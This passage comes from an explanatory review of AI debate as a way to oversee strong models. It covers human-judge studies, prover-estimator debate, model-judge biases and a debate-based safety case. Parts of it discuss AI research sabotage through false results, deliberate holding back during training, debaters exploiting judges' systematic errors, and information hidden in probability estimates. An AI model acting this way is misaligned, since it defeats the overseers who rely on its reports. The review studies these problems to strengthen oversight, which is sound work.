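This is evidence that human judges lean towards the side that presents more, but it is only a correlation, because the writers chose how much to write and those who wrote more may also have argued better. An extra quotation is also real evidence, worth 2.8 points even to judges who saw no arguments. The effect of length was small partly because the limit of 500 characters (about 80 words) kept one side from writing far more than the other.

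Each side in this study wrote a case for its own answer without responding to the other, and the judge had to compare the two cases. Of the 91 judges who completed a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading.

In the two-turn study that followed, professional writers wrote replies attacking the existing arguments, and judges gave one verdict before reading the replies and another afterwards. Parrish and colleagues kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per verdict, again with the story available. After the replies, these judges were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% when they saw only the story and quotations; the remaining verdicts were wrong answers or abstentions. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75%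 sure, wrong answers fell to about 13% with or without arguments. No difference between judging with and without arguments was significant.

The researchers read a sample of the replies and rated the average one above 7 out of 10. They found that at least 85% of the replies on each side clearly responded to the argument they were attacking. But several judges in the pilot said they had chosen the answer with more detail behind it, a rule that would favour whichever side wrote more.

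### Debate against consultancy

Michael and colleagues let their judges read the debate for as long as they liked, but showed them none of the story except the passages that the debaters quoted. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

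After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who was 90% sure would, on average, score higher by continuing if another round made them 92% sure. The penalty didn't apply to the debaters, but they still had to be brief because the judge could end the debate after any round.

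Judges in this study were more accurate after debates (84%) than after consultancies (74%), even though debaters revealed less of the story, about 3.5% compared with 5.8% for consultants. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to consultancy's 4.0, with the same total allowance per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote more because judges had no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. Judges in this study could treat an unanswered claim as evidence and decide how much weight to give it, whereas policy debate judges treat it as conceded.

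That inference depends on the opponent having had room to answer. If one side makes more claims than the other can refute in 750 characters, the lack of a reply to some of them is little evidence that they are true.

The study also tested GPT-4, then a leading model, as a debater and as a consultant. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was a poor debater by later standards. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

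Michael and colleagues point to three changes to explain why their judges benefited from debate when the earlier ones had not: debaters always had to expect another reply, judges could ask questions, and judges could not skim the story. The two results can both be true, because the studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to a set of quotations from both sides, whereas Michael and colleagues tested whether a second debater adds anything to the first.

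### AI debaters with human judges

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both sides. It generated 16 drafts of each speech, and a model without access to the story selected the one it rated most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they explained their verdicts and agreed with one another, not on their accuracy. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

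In one version, the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds. The debaters knew when the debate would end, and the judge could not question them, yet accuracy was as high as in the version with questions. Hiding the story therefore looks like the most important of the three changes that Michael and colleagues mentioned.

Judges were also fairly good at knowing when they were unsure. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts on finished transcripts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. An overseer could send the low-confidence cases for a longer check.

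Both teams read the debates that judges got wrong and listed the problems in each. A debate could have several problems, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Problem in debates with a wrong verdict | Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct side missed or misused important evidence | 46% | 67% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
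| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Quotations could not easily prove the correct answer | Not counted | 26% |
| The correct answer required a large inference | 4% | 14% |

The most common problem was that the correct side failed to use a passage that would have helped it. A better debater would fix many of these cases, though a better opponent might also find new ways to mislead the judge. Neither list had a category for judges swayed by the number of claims, so the table doesn't show how many of these verdicts were decided that way. Some of them could be among the cases where the judge overlooked a clear argument, since a good point is easier to miss among many others.

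### What a checked quotation can settle

In Khan and colleagues' system, a debater marks a passage as a quotation, and software searches the story for those exact words. The judge sees the quotation labeled as verified if the software finds them and unverified if it doesn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotations in yellow.

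Checked quotations make a long list of assertions less useful. A judge who reads ten claims about a story, two of them with verified quotations, can set the other eight aside unless the opponent accepts them, so the opponent does not have to refute each one. Limits on quotation also force debaters to choose which claims to support. With 250 characters, or about 40 words, a debater can support one or two claims properly, but ten claims would get about four words each.

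A genuine quotation can still be used to support a false conclusion. In one of the two-turn debates, the question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured a group of people. The correct answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer accurately quoted the ship on how displeased its masters would be if a passenger arrived damaged. The writer then argued that bounty hunters would want their captives undamaged, although the quotation didn't mention bounty hunters.

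The opponent replied that the story never mentioned bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, because a quotation shows only what the story contains. A judge who cannot read the story can ask the other side to quote a line that mentions them, and treat a failure to produce one as evidence for the opponent. This puts the burden on the side making the positive claim, which takes much less work than having the opponent prove that something is absent from 5,000 words.

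Accurate quotations can also mislead by omission. In 74% of the consultancies where Khan and colleagues' judges chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. Consultants could choose real passages that supported the wrong answer and leave out the one that disproved it. The quotation check cannot detect this, but an opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage.

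Thirteen of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, accuracy fell if debaters argued without quotations, and rose well above its usual level if they could only quote. Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done best with quotations and no arguments. In both cases, the debaters' own arguments seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one.

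Removing the arguments would still be drastic, because some correct answers depend on the mood of a story or on an inference from several scenes, and a judge may not see why a quotation matters until someone explains it. Outside reading tests, there may be no agreed text to search. Khan and colleagues expected that without verified evidence, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. They suggested that debates in other fields would need their own checks, such as experimental data for physics.

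### How judges' questions steered a debate

Michael and colleagues first tried debates in which the judge said nothing. Debaters could not tell whether they had already refuted a point, so opponents could lure them into arguing about it again. Nobody corrected the judges' basic misunderstandings. The debates also tended to end too soon, because the honest side overestimated how strong its case looked to someone who had not read the story. The researchers therefore let judges write to the debaters after every round.

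A debate about a story called *The Cool War* shows what this could achieve. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A correctly said he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B said he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

After the opening speeches, the judge gave B a 70% chance of being right, mistakenly thinking that A had not mentioned weapons. The judge asked A what a stolen ambulance had to do with the plan, and asked B to quote the whole conversation about the sale. A explained that Pashkov needed the ambulance so he could change places with an American colonel, and quoted a line about the colonel climbing into it. B called the ambulance irrelevant and quoted something else.

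The judge was now 60% sure of A, but asked A how the Cubans had been framed and asked B for the same conversation again. A quoted a line in which Pashkov left an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. B quoted as much of the conversation as the length limit allowed, including Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket, which fitted A's account. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of A, noting that A's evidence came later in the story and that B had not disputed it.

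The judge's questions worked much like cross-examination in court. If B moved on to new claims without answering a request, the judge would notice, and the request eventually brought out a passage that B had no reason to volunteer. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge did not reach the right answer. But Michael and colleagues picked this debate as an interesting example, so it shows that questions can help in this way but not how often they do.

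Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they could write to the debaters between rounds or only read the finished transcript. With three rounds, a judge had just two chances to intervene, and the AI debaters may already have covered what most judges wanted to know. Questions might matter more when debaters evade the issue or make more claims than the judge can follow. The judge could then name the two or three points that would decide the verdict and ignore the rest. None of these studies tested that use of questions.

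### Did the limits make a difference?

Judges in these debates were mostly accurate, but that does not show that the tight limits on claims helped them. Michael and colleagues limited every turn in the main experiment to 750 characters. They chose this limit after pilots in which debaters did not always use up longer limits and sometimes could not make a complete argument within shorter ones. Human debaters used 88% of their allowance, so the limit probably did restrain them. Its effect on the verdicts is unknown because no group in the main experiment debated under a different limit.

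Khan and colleagues varied the length of the arguments in a smaller experiment before their final test. Arguments were 80 to 110 words long in some debates and 300 to 350 in others. The experiment covered 32 questions and produced 578 verdicts, including some on consultancies. Accuracy for debates with finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% across all the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, so the extra length cannot have made a large difference.

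It could still have made a moderate difference. If the verdicts were split evenly between debates and consultancies and between short and long arguments, each group had about 145 verdicts. With groups of that size, only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more would be reliably detectable.

Among the team's other experiments, the first four had no enforced word limit, while the later ones capped each argument at 150 words. Accuracy was similar, but this comparison is looser because the questions, prompts and methods for choosing arguments also changed between experiments.

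Even a precise estimate from this design would not show what happens when one side makes 12 claims and the other has room to answer four, which is the question that matters most for claim volume. Both sides always had the same limit and were copies of the same model, so neither was likely to make many more claims than the other. Tripling the length of both cases shows only whether judges cope with more to read. To test whether a budget prevents a side from winning by volume, an experimenter would need debates in which one side tries to overwhelm the other, some with a cap and some without.

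The number of rounds is no more informative. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came after a single round, and another 8% came immediately after the judge switched sides, before anyone could respond to the judge's new reasoning. The researchers recommended requiring one more round in both situations. This seems sensible, but they did not report how many correct verdicts came after one round. Judges also chose when to stop, and may have stopped early on easy questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that model judges were equally accurate after one turn and two.

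In Khan and colleagues' survey, conducted before the team enforced any word limits, nine of the 16 judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six saw no difference. Seven thought more than three rounds would be useful. People can find a longer argument easier to judge because it explains more, or because it makes them feel better informed than they are.

### Debates with no text to quote

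More recent experiments with human judges have moved to real-world questions. Rahman and colleagues used contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and grouped judges by whether their views were mainstream or sceptical. Many people have opinions on these subjects before a debate starts, so judges' final accuracy (70.1% in that study) partly reflects what they already believed.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. In one debate, the correct statement was that the United States had held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. One AI debater described Concorde's commercial service. The other said that no country had built a reliable supersonic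 airliner, and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." There was no story to search and no quotation check, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater was inventing things.

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate was at most 600 words long, two-thirds of the maximum in Khan and colleagues' debates. Each of the 92 judges saw only one debate, answered both before and after it, and could not look anything up.

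Accuracy among the 92 debate judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one (35%), while four of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it (11%). Among the 80 consultancy judges, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than among the debate judges.

The debate judges began 10 points behind the consultancy judges in accuracy and finished 9 points ahead, but with groups this small, the final difference could easily be chance. The changes in judges' answers are better evidence for debate, because they compare each judge with the same person a few minutes earlier. Debate moved many more judges towards the right answer than away from it, while consultancy moved about as many in each direction.

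The final figure of 57.6% is also far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' debates. The judges, questions and debaters were all different, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing quotations alone. But one would expect such a gap if judges do much better when they can tell which evidence is genuine. Every debate had the same limit of 100 words per turn, so this study, too, gives no estimate of a claim budget's effect.

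### Several judges instead of one

An overseer could also ask several people to judge the same debate and combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues did this after the fact by sorting 216 people from three of their experiments into 72 panels of three. The members of each panel had read the same debate but answered separately. With a simple majority vote, panels went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident members had more influence, panels went from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it.

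These gains of about 19 points exaggerate the benefit of voting. The panels' members individually improved by 13 points, so most of the gain came from the debate. Comparing panels with individuals after the debate is more useful. Across the three experiments, about 59% of individual judges ended with the right answer. If three such judges make mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Weighting votes by confidence added two correct verdicts out of 72, which could be luck.

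Voting helps more when each judge is already good. Khan and colleagues had four to eight verdicts on each question, and found that weighting votes by confidence raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Judges making mistakes independently would again explain most of this gain, since the majority of three such judges, each right 88% of the time, would be right 96% of the time.

A panel of judges can correct mistakes that differ from one judge to the next, such as overlooking a key quotation, but not a mistake that most of them share. This is a serious weakness when one side makes many claims. If a long list of claims leaves each judge with only a 40% chance of choosing the right answer, a majority of three judges will be right 35% of the time, and a majority of seven only 29%. Carro and colleagues' panels, with votes weighted by confidence, were right 86% of the time when most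 members had started with a correct general belief about the subject, and 44% when most had started with a false one.

In a separate experiment, small groups of people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator, but this did not help either. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When one person held the discussion with two AI models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

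The panels also gave every member the whole debate to read, so each judge faced as many claims as a judge working alone. Members could instead divide the claims, each checking a few carefully and reporting the results to the others. Besides having more votes than a single judge, the panel could then check more claims, but only if its members had something to check them against.

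## Prover-estimator debate: sending the judge to one step

Judges in the debates about hidden stories read everything that both sides wrote. Recursive debate is meant for arguments too long for a judge to read in full. The debaters split an argument into parts, pick the part they disagree about, and split it again, until the part is small enough for the judge to decide.

Suppose Alice presents a 64-step calculation to show that a bridge can carry a certain load, and Bob has noticed a mistake in step 43. At each split, Alice states the result at the halfway point, so Bob can accept one half and dispute the other.

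| Round | Steps in dispute | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 33–48 |
| 3 | 33–48 | 41–48 |
| 4 | 41–48 | 41–44 |
| 5 | 41–44 | 43–44 |
| 6 | 43–44 | 43 |

The judge looks at the result of step 42 and decides whether step 43 follows from it. The judge doesn't check the other 63 steps. A calculation with 128 steps would need one more round, but the judge would still check only one step, so in principle Alice gains nothing by making more claims.

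*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a less tidy example, in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library (a collection of ready-made code). The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

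Both examples depend on the opponent knowing where the flaw is. The method fails on obfuscated arguments, which were a problem in OpenAI's physics debates, because neither debater knows where the flaw is. An earlier protocol avoided this problem by making the first debater write out the argument in full, but that gives up most of the savings from splitting it.

### What the prover and the estimator do

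Prover-estimator debate no longer requires Bob to pick out the flawed part. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches Alice's answer.
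2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination using those probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
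5. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the last level, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and the ruling replaces the random draw.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes rise at each level, so if Alice catches Bob late in the debate, she makes up for anything she lost earlier.

Suppose a claim is true but Bob gives it only a 20% chance. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into two subclaims, both true and both necessary. If Bob admits that both are certain, the original claim follows, and Alice gains 0.8 of that round's stake. Bob can stay consistent by giving the first subclaim 100% and the second 20%. Alice then gains nothing on average and pursues the second subclaim. Bob can repeat this only until the last level, where the judge rules that the claim is true and Alice gains 0.8 of the largest stake.

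### Why Bob does not need to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate obfuscation with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can use a quick test to find out that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

Alice divides the range that must contain the smaller factor into four intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these four claims is false. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to guess which one, and then guess again after every split. His chance of guessing right six times in a row is 1 in 4,096.

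In prover-estimator debate, Bob can report what both debaters know. The number is certainly not prime, exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 75% chance of being true. Any combination of true and false claims drawn from these probabilities contains one false claim, which agrees with Bob's opening estimate that the number has no chance of being prime, so Alice gains nothing from comparing the two.

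Alice cannot profit by pursuing an interval either. Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge could check one interval immediately. If Alice says that 75% is too low, Alice gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, which averages zero. Saying that it is too high also averages zero. To profit, Alice would need to know more than Bob about where the factor is. Alice has also missed the opening reward, which the honest answer, "not prime", would have earned.

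Bob's probabilities therefore only have to be good enough that Alice cannot, on average, tell whether they are too high or too low.

Asking for combinations also deals with repetition. Suppose Alice offers five versions of one reason, any of which would be enough to prove the claim, and Bob thinks the reason has a 60% chance of being true. If Bob treated the versions as independent, the chance that at least one was true would be about 99%. But Bob can say that the five are either all true or all false, which keeps the chance at 60%.

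### The theorem and the arguments it covers

The theorem guarantees that if Alice answers correctly, and can support the answer with subclaims that Alice also knows how to answer, Alice can earn at least a certain average reward against any Bob, however powerful. It also guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice who limits Alice's average reward to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions Alice gets right, plus a small margin. If Alice is right 90% of the time, this Bob holds Alice to about 90% of the honest reward. Developers could then use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked.

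The promise to an honest Alice also requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion is not too sensitive to the exact probabilities of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 60 of 90 studies do. Removing the majority would require overturning 15 of those 60, or a quarter. So if Bob's probability for each study is off by 1 percentage point, the probability of the conclusion can be off by at most 4 points.

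A calculation that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong is much less stable. Suppose every step is correct, but Bob says that exactly one is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His estimates give each step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance. Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can catch an error of only 1 percentage point on any single step. Bob could give the same probabilities for a calculation that did contain a hidden flaw. The protocol cannot distinguish these cases, so it rejects both. An honest Alice can therefore lose the debate because her argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest Alice win.

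Some arguments are more stable than others. When a claim depends on two halves, an error of 1 point in each can become an error of 2 points in the claim. If the error doubles at each of the six splits in the bridge calculation, it grows 64-fold, and the protocol takes as much work as checking every step. The protocol does better when each claim rests on plenty of evidence. With ten subclaims per split and three splits, an opponent guessing at random in ordinary recursive debate finds a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. If every split is as stable as the drug example, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to produce a useful training signal.

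Each split must also have few subclaims, because Bob must consider every combination of them. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. Ninety studies have about 10²⁷, so Alice would have to group them, and a narrow majority within one group would be less stable than the overall majority.

The original version of the proof, from June 2025, contained an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find it, because it constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting the probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

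### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work by debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. The length of the debate does not count. For a circuit of about a million gates, their limit works out at 23 bits, of which about 20 are Bob's directions to the disputed gate.

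The judge cannot do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can send them to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 20 bits has only about a million places they might look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach any of those bits, which requires reading about 20.

The same technique works for every question that debate can settle efficiently. Alice writes out, step by step, how a judge who had read the whole debate would reach a verdict. Bob points to a wrong step, and the real judge checks only that step. The judge reads about 23 bits if the full reasoning would take a million steps, and about 43 if it would take a trillion. Letting the judge choose at random what to read makes little difference.

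These figures are for debaters with unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the flaw and Alice cannot hide it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with realistic limits, human judgement and experiments on real language models among the open problems. In 2018, Irving and colleagues were similarly cautious, calling their own mathematical results "analogies only".

### Facts that matter only together

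The theory assumes that everyone knows how the answers to the subclaims determine the answer to the original claim. That is true of a calculation but often not of other arguments.

Suppose a thief must have been left-handed, known the alarm code and been in the building on Sunday. Of the 50 employees, ten meet each condition, but only Dana meets all three. If Alice and Bob agree that these three facts about Dana would identify the thief, they can send the judge to whichever one they dispute, such as whether Dana was there on Sunday. But Bob might accept all three facts and deny that they identify the thief, perhaps because a visitor could also have met the conditions. In that case, the judge has to consider the facts together.

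Deciding whether the facts are enough is manageable when there are three. With 30 facts of varying strength, that decision is the same as the original problem, and the judge can't make it by looking at any one fact. The OpenAI team had allowed for this by letting debaters ask which answer was better given everything said in a round, but its judges only had to read a short round.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in future protocols, debaters might write mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. This would help with long calculations, which are unstable, but someone would still have to decide how much the imperfect evidence proves.

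### When the judge's mistakes are predictable

Both theories also assume that the judge's small ruling is correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which uses the same mathematical framework, represents human judgement as a function that gives a fixed yes or no to each question. Other versions let the answer vary at random. The protocol can then ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers, but this does not help if people keep making the same mistake.

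Even a small question can be hard for a judge. The Florida judges who estimated how likely it was that carelessness had caused a barrel to fall had to combine only three numbers, and about 60% of them chose the wrong range. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Shah and colleagues cite Irving and Askell's 2019 proposal that debate will improve a judge's decisions only if the judge has a certain minimum ability.

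Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one correct step in 100. If the debaters send the judge to a random step of a sound argument, the honest side loses only 1% of the time. But a dishonest Bob may have learned which kinds of step this judge gets wrong, and he can win by steering the debate to one of them. If the errors are scattered independently, a sound argument of 64 steps has a 47% chance of containing at least one such step, and an argument of 500 steps has a 99% chance. So even though the judge reads only one step, the honest side is more likely to lose when its argument is longer.

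Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues' own panels did not test the worst case, because the debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for claims that judges tend to get wrong.

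Prover-estimator debate is also vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because its last payoff depends on the judge's ruling. If judges reliably accept a certain kind of false claim, Alice can steer the debate towards such a claim. Bob then loses if he gives that claim the low probability it deserves. Training would teach Bob to predict the judge's mistake, and the two debaters could end up agreeing on the wrong answer.

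Even a perfect judge would leave Alice some freedom. In the mathematical model from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a debater can shift each probability estimate by too little to lose the debate, and use the pattern of shifts to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for consistent shifts over several rounds reduces it, but gives the judge more work.

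### A safety case that uses the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the AI might sabotage this research, for example by reporting false results.

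One copy of the AI would advise researchers but could not run code. Another copy would work in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take people about 5 to 15 days. It might run for 12 hours and return something like a research paper, and the company would then reset the data centre. Nobody could easily check a stream of such papers line by line, so the company would train the AI through debate, with prover-estimator debate as the intended protocol.

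The safety case has to establish four things:

- The AI has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- Playing it well means giving honest answers in all but a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps that share small while the AI is in use.
- The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to support the second claim, but the theorem does so only if its assumptions hold. Judges must be reliable enough on the questions that reach them. Buhl and colleagues try to make this easier by excluding questions that involve value judgements and choosing a subject on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. Enough of the research questions must also have stable arguments. If few do, the protocol will be safe but not very useful, because it will often give no answer.

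The first claim is hard to establish because an AI might deliberately avoid certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. The average reward would then look stable even though a better strategy existed. One proposed check is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, the debaters were probably not holding back much. Buhl and colleagues had no reliable method for ruling out such holding back, and did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

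The limits on the setting matter a great deal, because a training method that is honest on average can still allow an occasional false result. Such a result may be tolerable in a paper that other researchers will follow up, but it would be much harder to accept if one wrong answer could cause a disaster.

### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading tests also used in the hidden-story debates. The prover claimed that one answer was correct and split that claim into subclaims. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

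The estimator trained after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, so that the estimator could adapt to each version of the prover. With a model of one billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed with training. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days.

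A sample debate shows two of the problems. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the story. If the prover cannot split a claim sensibly, the judge's ruling on the last subclaim has little bearing on the original question.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable through ordinary training, though they say their results do not refute the theory. They also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they tested only small models and shallow debates, which cannot establish that. Their rewards also differed from the protocol's, because they trained the estimator directly on the stand-in judge's labels for subclaims. In the theory, Bob's reward is whatever Alice loses, and the judge rules only at the end.

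The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Guan and Hou recommend testing them only after the models can learn the basic game. The prime-number example could be an easy test, since experimenters who multiply two large primes know which of Alice's claims is false. They could then check whether Bob learns to doubt each claim equally, and whether Alice still finds a way to gain an advantage.

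## Model judges given one critique or a few fact checks

Guan and Hou had larger models stand in for the human judge, as many debate researchers now do. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used model judges because they are cheaper and faster than people, and its experiments took about five million model calls. In one of the coding experiments described below, a debate and its verdict together cost about six cents, while Liu and colleagues paid each person $4.50 to judge one detective-story debate. Training needs far more verdicts than testing, because every practice debate needs at least one. Developers may also use an older model to supervise the training of a newer one, in which case the model judge is the actual overseer.

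Model judges can match people's average accuracy. In the debates about COVID-19 and climate claims, Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8% and a much smaller model 70.7%. But judges with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes, and Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgments but not those of weaker models. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which had models and people rate debate speeches, found that some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though strong models tended to give lower scores. Liu and colleagues used model judges to screen debates, which worked only to the extent that the same things sway models and people.

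*On scalable oversight* suggests that the differences may arise because developers train models mostly to answer questions, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. It recommends studies with human judges for comparison.

### Do model judges prefer longer answers?

Recent studies disagree about whether answer length affects model judges' verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on pairs of chatbot answers that human experts had already compared. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, practically zero. All the judges used the same instructions, so other instructions might give a different result.

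For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. An unbiased judge should call these ties. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that chose the longer answer 72% of the time and the shorter one 28% would score 0.44. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, but with only 50 pairs, both of these negative scores could be due to chance.

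Norman and colleagues had tested all five of these models and found no length preference in any. The difference probably comes from the answers being compared. In ordinary pairs, one answer is often clearly better, and length may matter only when the judge sees little other difference between the two. A judge who cannot follow the subject of a debate is often in that position.

Detail can mislead a judge even when length does not. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare two answers to a question about an image. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly more often than by guessing when it was wrong in half the pairs. Much of their apparent skill had come from choosing the more informative answer.

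On 30 pairs with the same content, two human annotators preferred the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time on average, while four of Soumik's five models preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. A debater trained with one of those models as its judge might learn to write lists that would have little effect on a human judge.

### One critique instead of a full debate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how much of a debate a model judge needs. One AI, the proposer, solves a problem, and another, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Both then make two further speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles about finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic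 had no hidden evidence to reveal.

A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics. It reports macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them is 61% accurate but scores only 0.38.

| Problems | Debaters / judge | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
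|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
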